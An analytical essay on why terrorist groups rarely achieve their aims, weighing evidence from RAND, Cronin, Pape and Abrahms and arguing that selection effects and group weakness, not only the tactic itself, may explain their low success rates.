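# Why Terrorist Groups Rarely Win: The Tactic or the Groups That Choose It

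## The record of terrorist groups and the problem of selection

Terrorism is deliberate violence against civilians by a non-state group, meant to influence a wider audience for a political end. The victims can rarely grant what the group wants, so the attackers rely on fear, losses or publicity to pressure someone who can, usually a government. Groups have used terrorism to pursue national independence, communist revolution, the withdrawal of foreign troops and a caliphate across the Muslim world.

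A few terrorist campaigns are famous for ending in victory. The Irgun fought the British in Palestine, EOKA fought them in Cyprus, the FLN fought the French in Algeria, and all three saw colonial rule end. Most groups do far worse, and political scientists disagree about why. Some blame the tactic, arguing that killing civilians hardens governments and cannot be turned into political power. Others blame the groups, which may be small, weak, badly controlled or held together by something other than politics, and might have failed whatever they did.

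### Counting the winners

The most widely quoted count comes from *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute. It covers the 648 terrorist groups that the two researchers could identify between 1968 and 2006. By 2006, 244 were still active, and another 136 had splintered, meaning that their members had joined other groups and continued their attacks. The remaining 268 had ended, and so had their violence. Police and intelligence services broke up 107 of these, armies defeated 20, 114 moved into ordinary politics, and 27 won.

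The common figure of 4 percent comes from dividing 27 by 648, which gives 4.2 percent but counts every surviving group as a failure, though some might still win. Jones and Libicki give 10 percent because they divide by 268, which leaves out the groups that splintered, even though those had not won either. Dividing by all 404 groups that had ended gives 6.7 percent, probably the fairest of the three figures.

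In this count, a group achieved "victory" if it stopped because its aims had come about, whether or not it caused the change. Jones and Libicki give the example of several Armenian groups that disbanded when the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent. They judge that terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome in most of the victories. But the count excludes partial successes. It assigns each group a single main reason for ending, and a group that settled for part of what it wanted falls under politics. For example, RENAMO, a rebel group in Mozambique, signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in parliament two years later. A study of concessions, meaning policy changes in the direction a group or its supporters want, would therefore have to examine the 114 political endings as well as the 27 victories.

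Cronin (2010), a professor of strategy at the US National Defense University, used a narrower sample. She began with more than 800 groups in a public database and kept the 457 that had mounted sustained campaigns, had political goals and deliberately attacked noncombatants. She coded each group's achievement as none, limited, substantial or full, with full meaning something like independence for a territory or control of the government. As in the RAND count, a group gets credit for any aim achieved during its lifetime, no matter who achieved it. Fewer than 5 percent of the groups prevailed, according to a 2012 article by the political scientist Max Abrahms, quoted in the essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*.

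Later estimates are similar. The review article *The effectiveness of terrorism* considers the two counts alongside a 2012 study by Leonard Weinberg and reports that between 7 and 13 percent of groups achieved some or all of their aims. This range is higher than Cronin's 5 percent, probably because achieving "some or all" aims is an easier test than prevailing. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Cronin and the RAND researchers used overlapping data and both counts end in 2006.

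Much of the disagreement over whether terrorism works comes from different standards of success. Robert Pape counted six successes in eleven suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. But he counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two separate victories, which Abrahms criticized in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). Few Palestinian groups would have described their goal that way. Peter Krause, whose work the review discusses, applied a single standard to the rival studies and found much less disagreement than their titles suggest. Little dispute therefore remains about the low success rate itself.

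### Why a low success rate is a puzzle

Much research on terrorism starts from the strategic model. Its core assumptions are that a group has reasonably stable political goals, that its members weigh terrorism against other options, such as elections, strikes or guerrilla war against the army, and that they choose terrorism because they expect it to serve their goals better. Jones and Libicki similarly assume that groups choose terrorism deliberately from several means and reconsider as circumstances change.

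A success rate near 4 percent is hard to reconcile with the third assumption. People who fight for political gains should notice that they hardly ever win them, and give up or try something else. Abrahms lists this failure first among seven puzzles for the model, in a 2008 article that *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* quotes at length.

The puzzle is real but easy to overstate. The strategic model compares options, so a 4 percent success rate makes terrorism a bad choice only if something else would have worked better. Suppose a band of sixty people faces a stable government that ignores them. Petitions might give them a 1 percent chance of success, and open war none. Terrorism, at 4 percent, would then be their best option, though still a poor one. A party with a decent chance of winning the next election would do much worse by choosing terrorism at the same odds.

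Groups may also be wrong about their chances, since the model requires only that they *expect* a return. The economist Herbert Simon distinguished between choices that achieve their goal and choices reached by sensible reasoning, which can still fail. Militants who remember the victory in Algeria but have never heard of the hundreds of groups that vanished may be reasoning well from an unrepresentative sample. *The effectiveness of terrorism* lists such ignorance among the possible reasons people keep using the tactic. This explanation is less convincing for long-lived groups, which have had decades to learn from their own results.

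Either way, the counts don't show how well the same groups would have done without terrorism, which is the comparison that would settle the matter. Abrahms made this criticism of Cronin's figures in *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends* (Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues, 2011). He wrote that her numbers did not show whether terrorism does worse than other forms of protest, or whether the tactic itself is at fault. She had not controlled for traits that often go with terrorism and also make failure likely, such as extreme demands. Cronin agreed that her analysis, which was meant to learn how campaigns end, did not compare terrorism with other types of violence.

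### Separating the tactic from the groups

People in hospital die at a higher rate than people at home, mainly because sick people go to hospital. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who enters a category and would appear even if the category had no effect on them. Similarly, terrorist groups may fail so often because the groups that take up terrorism were already likely to fail.

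A little notation makes the worry exact. Let *T* be 1 for a group that uses terrorism and 0 for a group that does not. Let *Y* be 1 for a group that achieves its aims and 0 for one that fails. *E* stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among groups for which". The average of a string of ones and zeros is just the share of ones, so *E*[*Y* | *T*=1] is the success rate of the groups that use terrorism, and *E*[*Y* | *T*=0] is the success rate of the groups that do not. Then:

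*E*[*Y* | *T*=1] − *E*[*Y* | *T*=0] = effect of the tactic on those who use it + difference in what the two sets of groups would have achieved without it

The left side is the raw gap between users and non-users, which anyone with good enough data can calculate. The last term on the right is the selection effect.

To see why the equation must hold, give every group two possible outcomes. Write *Y*₁ for what it would achieve with terrorism and *Y*₀ for what it would achieve without. Users show the world their *Y*₁, and non-users show their *Y*₀, so the raw gap is *E*[*Y*₁ | *T*=1] − *E*[*Y*₀ | *T*=0]. Now subtract and add back the same quantity, *E*[*Y*₀ | *T*=1], which is the success that the terrorist groups would have had if they had used other means:

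raw gap = (*E*[*Y*₁ | *T*=1] − *E*[*Y*₀ | *T*=1]) + (*E*[*Y*₀ | *T*=1] − *E*[*Y*₀ | *T*=0])

The first bracket is the effect of terrorism on the groups that used it, comparing their outcomes with those they would have had without it. The second compares the outcomes the two sets of groups would have had if neither had used terrorism. *E*[*Y*₀ | *T*=1] appears in both brackets, but nobody can observe it, because those groups did use terrorism. The counts by Cronin and by Jones and Libicki include only groups that used terrorism, so they supply only *E*[*Y* | *T*=1].

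An invented example shows how far the raw gap can mislead. Suppose 1,000 groups have political grievances, and 200 of them are strong and 800 are weak. Thirty percent of the strong groups and 2 percent of the weak ones win whatever they do, so terrorism has no effect on any group's chance of winning. But 75 percent of the weak groups choose terrorism, compared with 10 percent of the strong ones.

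| | Groups | Use terrorism | Users who win | Do not use it | Non-users who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 20 | 6 | 180 | 54 |
| Weak | 800 | 600 | 12 | 200 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | 18 (2.9%) | 380 | 58 (15.3%) |

Strong groups win 30 percent of the time and weak groups 2 percent, whether or not they use terrorism. Overall, though, groups that avoid terrorism win about five times as often as groups that use it. In the equation, the raw gap is about −12.4 percentage points, the effect of the tactic is zero, and selection accounts for the whole gap. Someone who saw only the bottom row would probably conclude, mistakenly, that terrorism ruins a cause.

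The example also shows that a low success rate is compatible with terrorism helping groups, hurting them or having no effect. If terrorism doubled a weak group's chance of winning from 2 to 4 percent, users would win 30 times in 620, or 4.8 percent. They would still win much less often than non-users, even though the tactic helped them. If terrorism instead halved a weak group's chance to 1 percent, users would win 12 times, or 1.9 percent. In both cases, as in the original example, fewer than 5 percent of the terrorist groups succeed, which is what Cronin found.

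The invented example resembles the real world only if strength is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the choice of terrorism and the outcome. The RAND data suggest that it affects the outcome. Jones and Libicki report that over a quarter of the groups whose membership passed 10,000 won, and that groups with fewer than 1,000 members seldom did, so the invented figures of 30 and 2 percent are not wildly off. Only 30 groups ever passed 10,000 members, and nearly two-thirds had fewer than 100.

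Size may be partly a result of success, since people like to join a side that seems likely to win, and Jones and Libicki warn that groups that last longer have more time to recruit. The larger gap in the argument is that every group in their data used terrorism, so the data cannot show whether weak groups are more likely to choose it. Testing that requires a sample that includes groups that did not use terrorism.

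### Where selection enters

The 1,000-group example contains only selection into the tactic, where a group's circumstances, such as weakness or a lack of alternatives, affect whether it takes up terrorism. The African National Congress existed for half a century before it turned to violence in the 1960s. At his trial in 1964, Nelson Mandela argued that legislation had closed off every lawful way of opposing white supremacy. If he was right, the ANC had almost no chance of succeeding by lawful means when it chose violence, and it would be odd to judge that choice against the record of parties that were free to campaign.

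A group's ambition can also affect both its choice of tactics and its chances of success. Jones and Libicki found no victories among groups that wanted a social revolution or an empire spanning several countries. Such goals are so hard to reach that peaceful groups with the same program would presumably fail too. If extreme goals also make groups more willing to kill civilians, terrorism will have a lower success rate even if the tactic itself doesn't reduce a group's chances.

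Individuals also select themselves into groups. A clandestine group that kills people attracts a different sort of person from a trade union, and if many recruits join mainly for comradeship or excitement, the group may pursue its political program badly whatever method it uses. Departures also change a group's membership. In the 1980s the Italian government offered shorter sentences to militants who broke with their groups and informed on them, and 389 had accepted by 1989. Those who stayed were probably less willing to compromise, on average, than those who left.

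Selection into membership is harder to handle than the example, because a group's choice of tactic influences who wants to belong to it. If a movement turns to bombing and its moderates leave, the poor quality of the remaining members is partly a consequence of terrorism. A researcher who controls for the kind of members a group has would then remove part of the effect being studied. It is safe to control for a group's strength before its first attack, but not for the character of its membership ten years later.

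Researchers' sources and inclusion rules also affect which groups enter a dataset. RAND's database relies on media reports, and until 1998 it tracked only international incidents, so it could easily miss a group that kept its attacks inside one country. Jones and Libicki suspect that tiny groups in rich countries with extensive media were more likely to be included than similar groups elsewhere. Tiny groups rarely win, so overrepresenting them would lower the measured success rate. Cronin's rule has the opposite effect because it excludes groups that struck once and disappeared, most of which presumably achieved nothing.

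The choice of years matters because it determines which campaigns are counted. The RAND count begins in 1968, when the database does, and the struggles of the Irgun, EOKA and the FLN were over by then. A count that began in 1945 would include much more of the period of decolonization, when imperial governments were often already looking for a way out. Nobody knows what success rate it would give, since the minor failures of those years are less well documented than the victories. Lists of current groups are also biased. Abrahms's 2006 study used the 28 organizations on the US State Department's terrorist list, all still active. He had a good reason for choosing the list, which was to avoid favoring well-known victories, but it would omit any group that had won everything it wanted and disbanded.

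Selection into the label "terrorist" is the hardest kind to correct for. In the exchange that Alterman and colleagues published, the historian Richard English pointed out that many of Cronin's groups often attacked soldiers. He asked whether EOKA was carrying out terrorism when it attacked civilians and doing something else when it attacked the British army, in the same campaign and by similar methods. Cronin held to her definition. She does not even classify the 1983 bombing of the US Marine headquarters in Beirut as terrorism, because its targets were combatants. Her position is consistent, but it makes the strongest groups the most likely to leave the category before they win, because a group has less need to attack civilians as it gets stronger. Some of the groups she studied grew into insurgencies that could fight mainly against armies, or into full factions in a civil war.

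Jones and Libicki report that victory accounted for 25 percent of endings among groups that had become involved in an insurgency, compared with 10 percent among terrorist groups in general. Classifying those insurgents as rebels instead of terrorists therefore lowers the measured success rate of terrorism. Governments also change the label, sometimes after the outcome is known. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham was on the American terrorist list when it led the offensive that took Damascus in December 2024, but the United States removed it the following July, so a later researcher working from the current list would not find it. Some studies, such as Page Fortna's, begin with civil wars and then sort the rebel groups by what they did to civilians. They avoid at least this problem, since a group's inclusion does not depend on its label.

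## The view that attacking civilians defeats its own purpose

In his 2006 article on why terrorism fails, Max Abrahms argued against the view, held by many political scientists, that terrorism often succeeds. They had a theory of how it does so and some figures to support it.

### How violence is supposed to become power

Kydd and Walter had set out the theory in the previous issue of the same journal. Their paper, *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), treats terrorist attacks as costly signals, meaning acts too demanding for a bluffer to copy. Terrorist groups are too weak to take what they want by force, so they have to change what other people believe about them. A threat alone rarely does this, because anyone can make one. Kydd and Walter imagine al-Qaida warning the United States on September 10, 2001, that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless US troops left Saudi Arabia. The warning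 might have caused concern, but it would not have had nearly the effect of the attacks.

They describe five strategies, which differ in whom the group wants to influence and how.

| Strategy | Whom the group wants to influence | How the violence should help |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | The enemy government | It shows that keeping the present policy will go on costing lives |
| Intimidation | The population | It shows that the group can punish disobedience and that the government cannot stop it |
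| Provocation | The group's own community, by way of the enemy | The government hits back indiscriminately and drives people toward the group |
| Spoiling | The enemy government | It makes moderates on the group's side look weak or untrustworthy, so peace talks collapse |
| Outbidding | The group's own community | It shows more resolve than rival groups have |

Of these strategies, attrition is the closest to coercion, which means getting a government to change its policy by threatening or inflicting harm. Kydd and Walter expect attrition to work best against a government that has little at stake, has reasons to limit its retaliation, and cannot tolerate many casualties. The United States left Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of its Marine barracks because it had little at stake there. After September 11 it had much more at stake, and it invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.

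The other strategies can succeed without any concession. A spoiler succeeds when negotiations fail, and an outbidder succeeds when its rivals lose supporters. A study that counts only government concessions will therefore record some successful violence as failure.

### Pape's evidence that suicide attacks pay

Kydd and Walter claim that terrorism often works, and they cite as support Robert Pape's count of six successes in eleven suicide campaigns. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), Pape recorded 188 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001, 179 of which belonged to organized campaigns. Among the campaigns that had ended, he counted as successes those in which the target government had made a significant move toward the group's goals. He writes that, by the same standard, military and economic coercion between states generally works less than a third of the time.

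American and French forces left Lebanon completely. Israel withdrew from most of southern Lebanon in 1985, from parts of Gaza in 1994 and from several West Bank towns in 1995, and it released the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin in 1997. Sri Lanka opened talks with the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state.

The evidence for coercion is strong in some of these cases. Of Lebanon, for example, Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs, "We couldn't stay there and run the risk of another suicide attack". The evidence is weak for Yassin's release. Israel freed Yassin to recover agents whom Jordan had captured after a failed assassination, and Pape accepts that Hamas probably attributed the release to American and Jordanian pressure.

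Gaza is an intermediate case. Israel had agreed in the Oslo Accords to complete its withdrawal by April 13, 1994, but talks had stalled over the size of the Palestinian police force and the right to prosecute certain crimes. Hamas killed 15 Israeli civilians in two suicide attacks, on April 6 and 13. On April 18 Israel's parliament voted to withdraw and effectively accepted the Palestinian position on both points. Pape argues that the attacks sped up the withdrawal and quotes Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin saying the right response was to accelerate the negotiations. Even if Pape is right, Hamas changed only the timing and some terms of a withdrawal Israel had already promised.

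Pape's definition of terrorism does not require civilian victims. He considers coercion clear in three cases. In the campaign against American and French forces, two attacks on military barracks caused 299 of the 384 deaths. Before Israel's 1985 withdrawal, Hezbollah's suicide attackers hit only posts of the Israeli army and its local ally. The Tamil Tigers targeted warships, army camps and political leaders. The three doubtful cases all involve Hamas, which was killing mostly civilians. If terrorism means attacking civilians, Pape's evidence that it works is limited to the three weakest of his six successes.

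Pape's data also lack a comparison group. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* that the data contain only cases in which groups used suicide attacks. They were criticizing his conclusions about what causes suicide terrorism, but the gap also affects his conclusions about its rewards.

Pape himself expected more ambitious campaigns to fail. None of the six gains involved an interest central to the target's security or wealth, and Israel could send its troops back into the areas they had left.

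### Abrahms's comparison of civilian and military targets

Abrahms compared the 42 stated policy objectives of the 28 groups on the State Department's list with what the groups had achieved. He coded each outcome as a total success, partial success, limited success or no success, and counted total and partial successes as wins. He also tried to err in the groups' favor. For example, he credited every win to terrorism, even where a peace process might have contributed, and did not penalize groups for provoking a response that set their cause back.

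The groups still achieved only three of their 42 objectives, or 7 percent. Hezbollah expelled foreign peacekeepers from southern Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli forces in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka. Abrahms points out that economic sanctions, which have a poor reputation, succeeded 34 percent of the time in the most authoritative study. Governments that impose sanctions are much stronger than terrorist groups, but he replies that anyone who blames the groups' weakness for these failures has conceded that they seldom coerce governments. He is right, but this leaves open whether the tactic or the weakness is responsible.

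Abrahms's more important finding is about targets. A group can get on the list by deliberately attacking civilians even if it mostly fights soldiers. So he used RAND's records of attacks to separate the groups that mainly attacked civilians from those that mainly attacked military and diplomatic targets, which he calls guerrilla groups. His coding gives the following totals.

| Main target | Objectives | Achieved | Territorial objectives | Achieved |
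|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 28 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Military or diplomatic | 14 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 42 | 3 (7%) | 8 | 3 |

Abrahms's two descriptions of this result seem to conflict because they cover different groups. The 7 percent covers all the groups, while his statement in openDemocracy's *Insurgency vs. terrorism* that organizations which primarily attack civilians do not achieve their political aims refers to the top row, where the rate is zero. That rate depends on leaving out "limited" successes, which he treated as neither success nor failure. Three of the 28 objectives in the top row were limited successes, one of them because Hamas had gained territory in Gaza. He later made a softer claim in Political Violence at Glance's *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015), writing that hardly any terrorist groups have achieved their demands.

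Zero successes in 28 objectives is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If these groups' true success rate were 4 percent, a sample of that size would contain no successes about a third of the time. The contrast between the rows depends on two organizations, because two of the nine guerrilla groups achieved something and none of the nineteen groups that mainly attacked civilians did. If the choice of target made no difference, both successful groups would be guerrillas by chance about one time in ten.

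The two sets of groups also had different aims. More than a third of the guerrilla groups' objectives were territorial, compared with about a tenth for the groups that attacked civilians, and every success in the sample was territorial. *Do Terrorists Win?* (2016) raises the possibility that terrorism "works" only where political change is relatively easy. Abrahms answers that groups attacking civilians failed even when their aims were territorial. But they had only three such aims, none of which would have been easy to achieve by any method: an American withdrawal from the Persian Gulf, an independent Basque country and a Kurdish state.

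The list also includes no group that avoided attacking civilians, so Abrahms was comparing heavy users of terrorism with lighter ones. The two groups he counted as successful both killed many civilians. One of them, the Tamil Tigers, killed 91 people with a truck bomb at a bank in Colombo in January 1996.

Abrahms answered some of these objections in 2012 with a larger study of 125 violent campaigns by non-state groups. He again compared campaigns against civilians with those against military targets, and found that governments were far less likely to make concessions when the victims were civilians. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, the disadvantage remained after he accounted for the fighting capacity of both sides and the scale of the group's aims. In the invented example of 1,000 groups, this would be like comparing groups of similar strength.

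This is much better evidence than the 2006 count, and it is hard to explain by weakness alone. But statistical controls account only for traits researchers have measured. Suppose some leaders cannot control their fighters, who kill civilians against orders, and governments refuse to bargain with those leaders because those leaders could not enforce a deal. Civilian deaths and political failure would then go together even among groups with equal strength and the same aims.

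### What counts as success

Pape and Abrahms disagree mostly because they apply different standards. Pape counts any significant move toward a group's goals as a success, while Abrahms asks whether the group achieved all or much of its stated objective. Pape credits Hamas with three gains, but Abrahms credits it with one limited success because Gaza makes up less than 2 percent of the land Hamas claims. Only one of Pape's eleven campaigns (9 percent) achieved its territorial goal in full, which is close to Abrahms's figure of 7 percent.

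Abrahms's measure would tend to miss partial gains, like that of a union that strikes for a 10 percent raise and gets 4 percent. Pape's measure counts partial gains but not losses over the same period. By his own account, Israeli settlement in the occupied territories almost doubled during the years in which he credits Hamas with winning concessions.

Abrahms also leaves out intermediate aims such as publicity and support, though he agrees that terrorism often achieves them. Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli athletes and coaches at the 1972 Munich Olympics, and two years later Yasser Arafat addressed the UN General Assembly. Abrahms is less willing to count provocation as a success. He argues in Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* that compliance and overreaction are opposite responses, and that if both count as success then terrorism can never fail. After September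 11 the United States increased its troops in the Persian Gulf about fifteenfold. Many observers then decided that Osama bin Laden had wanted this, although he had spent years demanding that the troops leave. Provocation may still be a strategy, but the evidence for it should come from what a group said or wrote before the attack rather than from the attack's results.

Thomas (2014) raises a different objection in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*. She takes the rise of terrorism since the early 1980s, for which she cites Pape, as a sign that groups reasonably expect some gain from it. Pape's figures do show suicide attacks increasing, from 31 in the 1980s to 104 in the 1990s, but he reports in the same article that terrorist incidents overall fell from 666 in 1987 to 348 in 2001. The trend therefore supports her argument less than she suggests. Her argument may fit suicide attacks better, unless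 groups overestimated what those attacks had achieved.

### Why killing civilians might harden a government

Abrahms explains the failure with correspondent inference, a theory that the social psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. People cannot see one another's motives, so they often infer them from the effects of what they do. In Jones's example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter and concludes that she wanted quiet.

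An attack on civilians kills some people and frightens many more. It may also damage the economy and lead the government to restrict civil liberties. According to Abrahms, the public concludes that the attackers wanted these effects and that their real goal is to destroy the society, whatever they have demanded. A concession then looks pointless, since people with that goal would keep attacking anyway. Voters turn against compromise, and a government that might have traded territory for peace no longer sees a reason to. He thinks attacks on soldiers are different because the public reads them as a protest against what the soldiers are doing.

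Coercion requires a believable promise to stop as well as a believable threat. On Abrahms's account, each attack on civilians makes that promise harder to believe. He could still accept Kydd and Walter's point that violence makes the threat believable.

His best evidence comes from Russia. In the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, Chechen guerrillas mostly fought Russian soldiers inside Chechnya. About 70 percent of Russians opposed the war, and it ended with an agreement that gave Chechnya something close to independence. In September 1999, bombs in three apartment buildings killed 229 civilians, and the Russian government blamed Chechens. Afterwards only 15 percent of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. Six months after the bombings, 73 percent wanted the army to advance into Chechnya and 19 percent wanted negotiations. In one poll 71 percent still liked the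 idea of trading land for peace. But Russians no longer trusted the Chechens to keep such a deal, as the theory predicts, and the reason they gave most often was the terrorist attacks.

Other events complicate the comparison. Militants based in Chechnya invaded neighboring Dagestan in August 1999, which would have hardened opinion even without the bombs in Moscow. The first war also included a counterexample. In June 1995, Chechen fighters seized more than a thousand hostages at a hospital in the Russian town of Budyonnovsk, and the government agreed to a ceasefire and peace talks.

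In one poll after September 11, only 15 percent of Americans agreed that US foreign policy was part of the reason for al-Qaida's attacks. President George W. Bush, seeing that people were afraid to fly, said that the terrorists "want us to stop flying", though al-Qaida had said nothing about flying. Abrahms admits that the United States would never have fully accepted al-Qaida's demands, given its interests in the Middle East, so misunderstanding can explain only part of the refusal.

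His Israeli case fits the theory least well. During the first Palestinian uprising, from December 1987 to January 1991, Palestinians killed 20 Israeli civilians. Only 15 percent of demonstrations were violent, and most of the violence was rock-throwing at soldiers. Yet in a December 1990 poll, 66 percent of Israelis said that the uprising was against the existence of Israel. Those who saw it as mainly violent were more likely to believe this, whatever their politics. Abrahms takes this as support, but under his theory attacks on soldiers should not produce such a reaction. People who already believed that Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel may also have been quicker to see the protests as violent.

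Abrahms chose cases in which the public misread a group's aims and then resisted concessions. These cases illustrate how the process could work, but not how often it happens. He also suggests that the effect may fade, since Russians and Americans later became more willing to reduce their countries' involvement in Chechnya and the Muslim world.

### The record of states

Even if attacks on civilians do harden opinion, the groups' weakness might still explain most of the failures. Abrahms doubts that only weak groups attack civilians. He argues that new groups usually begin with military targets and turn to civilians as they become stronger, and he cites the Chechens, al-Qaida and the first Palestinian uprising. Three examples are thin evidence, and al-Qaida fits poorly because its 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, three years before September 11, killed mostly African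 civilians.

States provide a better test of the tactic itself. Pape notes that in nearly all cases of military coercion, the stronger side makes the demands. An air force also has a chain of command and far more firepower than any terrorist group. If bombing civilians fails for states too, small size and poor discipline cannot fully explain why terrorist groups fail.

Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns in his 1996 book *Bombing to Win*. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians to make resistance more painful, from denial, which convinces a government that it cannot win on the battlefield. He concluded that successful coercion came from denial and that punishing civilians with conventional bombs rarely worked. Japan was the most extreme case. Between March and August 1945, American bombers attacked its 62 largest cities and killed more than 85,000 people in a single raid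 on Tokyo, but conventional bombing did not make Japan surrender. Pape's 2003 article gives the total dead as nearly 800,000, which is probably a mistake, since the official American survey reported about 330,000 dead and about 800,000 dead and injured combined.

Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the argument statistically in 2001, using attempts to coerce opponents with air power between 1917 and 1999. Attackers succeeded more often when they could exploit the target's military vulnerability, but how vulnerable its civilians were made no difference.

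The Netherlands is a possible exception. It surrendered in May 1940 after German aircraft destroyed the center of Rotterdam and Germany threatened to do the same to Utrecht. But German troops were already overrunning the country, so denial could explain the surrender as well as punishment does. The political scientist Alexander Downes found a clearer exception in the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. The British burned farms and held Boer families in camps, where tens of thousands died. This helped defeat the guerrillas, largely by cutting them off from food and shelter, which a small terrorist group cannot do to a state.

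Selection can also distort the record of states. A government that would give in to bombing may give in to the threat of it, so the governments that are bombed are mainly those less likely to give in. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes argued that states tend to attack civilians when a war has become long and brought heavy losses, or when they want to annex the land where those civilians live. States that attack civilians out of desperation may then do badly because of the problems that led them to do it.

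Pape, like Kydd and Walter, also warns against treating states and terrorist groups alike, because they face different constraints. Pape thinks suicide attacks coerce somewhat better than conventional bombing, since a society can adjust to air raids more easily than it can stop individual attackers. Still, weakness cannot explain why burning Japan's cities did not produce a surrender in 1945, because the United States was winning the war and had almost complete command of the air over Japan. Japan's unusual willingness to go on fighting may be part of the reason.

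## The view that terrorism is chosen by weak and badly controlled groups

Few terrorist groups have been nearly as strong as the United States was in 1945, and many political scientists think this weakness explains most of their failures. They argue that a group takes up terrorism because it is too weak to do anything more demanding, and that the same weakness would have made it fail anyway. A related argument is that leaders in hiding cannot watch their members closely, so members kill people and spend money in ways that damage the cause.

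### The weapon of the weak

Crenshaw (1981) gave a classic statement of this argument in *The Causes of Terrorism*, calling the idea that terrorism is a weapon of the weak "hackneyed but apt". She argued that terrorism appeals to groups that face a much more powerful government and believe they have few options, because it is cheap and simple and might bring a large reward. Terrorism needs only a few committed people, while a strike needs thousands of workers and a guerrilla war needs recruits, weapons and somewhere to train.

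Crenshaw distinguished between groups that are weak because a government represses them and groups that are weak because they are unpopular. Repression may keep a movement small even though many people share its aims, and she notes that the Algerian FLN won mass support during its war. By contrast, most groups active in Western Europe and Japan in the 1970s could have campaigned legally, but their causes had no mass appeal. The claim that terrorist groups would have lost anyway fits these unpopular groups best. A movement with hidden support may do well if its opponent weakens, as France had after its defeat in Indochina.

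She also names impatience as a reason for choosing terrorism, which fits the claim less well. A group that could have built a following over ten years but would not wait may have given up a better chance of winning. If so, its early weakness is a poor guide to what it could have achieved.

In *Power in Numbers*, DeNardo (1985) made popular support central to the argument. According to Fortna's summary in *Choosing Terror* (2014), dissidents with few supporters go underground instead of protesting openly because they lack safety in numbers. Repression can also reduce a movement to its hard core. Moderates compromise or give up, and the "purist elements" who remain are the most likely to turn to terrorism. A movement in that position was already losing before its first attack. Fortna objects that DeNardo does not explain why purists should be more willing to use terrorism.

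Ethan Bueno de Mesquita turned a similar idea into a formal model in 2011, which the political scientist Jacob Shapiro describes in a review article for the *Special Double Issue on Terrorist Decision-Making* (Forest, 2012). In the model, rebels decide whether to fight and then how. They gain more from terrorism than from open rebellion unless enough people will join them.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this affects terrorism's record. Suppose terrorism gives any group a 4 percent chance of winning, because it takes only a few people, while open rebellion adds one percentage point for every 100 people who join. Rebellion is then the better choice only for groups that can recruit more than 400 people. A group with 60 potential fighters should choose terrorism, which gives it a 4 percent chance instead of 0.6, while a group with 3,000 should choose rebellion, which gives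 it 30 percent instead of 4. If every group chooses correctly, terrorist groups will win far less often than rebels, even though rebelling would have lowered each terrorist group's chances.

Shapiro adds that the full model helps explain why successful counterinsurgency sometimes increases terrorism. A rebel movement that loses enough of its followers falls below the threshold and turns to terrorism, so its decline causes the terrorism rather than resulting from it.

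### Different kinds of weakness

Scholars mean several things by "weak", and Fortna separates them because they need not go together. The table is based on her list.

| Kind of weakness | Why it might lead to terrorism | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting capacity | The group cannot beat soldiers, and civilians are easier to attack | Some well-armed groups, such as the Tamil Tigers, also attacked civilians |
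| Popular support | Too few people will join a mass protest or a guerrilla army | Terrorism can itself win or lose supporters |
| Territory | A group in hiding has nowhere to train or to base larger units | Some scholars build the lack of territory into their definition of terrorism |
| Size | A small team is enough | Estimates of size may depend on how much violence a group commits |
| Stage of the conflict | New groups have not built an army, and losing groups are desperate | Terrorism could be most common early or late |

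The Tupamaros, a left-wing group in Uruguay in the late 1960s and early 1970s, were strong if measured by their many sympathizers but weak if measured by territory. They held none, so they had to hide in cities that the government controlled.

The stage of the conflict is the hardest of the five to assess. The psychologist Ariel Merari wrote that all terrorist groups "wish to be guerillas when they grow up", which suggests that they use terrorism early and abandon it as they gain strength. Other scholars expect terrorism from groups that are close to defeat. If both are right, terrorism should be common at the beginning and end of a conflict and rarer in between, and a study that averaged over whole wars might find no pattern.

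Popular support, like size, can be both a cause and a result of what a group does. A group that began with terrorism because it was weak may look strong later if its attacks won supporters, or even weaker if they drove supporters away.

### How small most groups are

Most organizations in terrorism databases have done very little. *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak* (Asal and Rethemeyer 2008) found that only 39 percent of 395 terrorist organizations operating between 1998 and 2005 had killed anyone. Larger organizations and those with more allies were more likely to kill, and some of the others were not serious about what they were doing.

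Groups that have killed nobody help explain why so few terrorist groups win. Such a group has hardly tested whether killing civilians can coerce a government, yet in a count of winners and losers its failure counts as much as that of a group that killed thousands. Weakness is only part of the reason these groups killed nobody. Leftist, anarchist and environmentalist groups were far less likely to kill than religious ones, and some of them probably avoided killing on principle.

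An older and larger database shows a similar pattern. *How Armed Groups Fight* (De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca, 2015) began with 2,248 groups active between 1970 and 1997, of which 53 percent had killed no one. Some entries were only labels, such as "Palestinians". The study kept only the 122 named groups, about 5 percent of the total, that had lasted more than a year and had killed at least ten people in more than ten attacks.

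Even in this select sample, 64 percent of the groups that operated in secret had fewer than 500 recruits. But de la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca think territory matters more than size. They coded a group as holding territory if it had camps inside the country, maintained roadblocks or ruled over local people. Rebels who hold territory can store weapons, train recruits and tax the population. Groups without territory have to hide, which limits them to quick, covert attacks.

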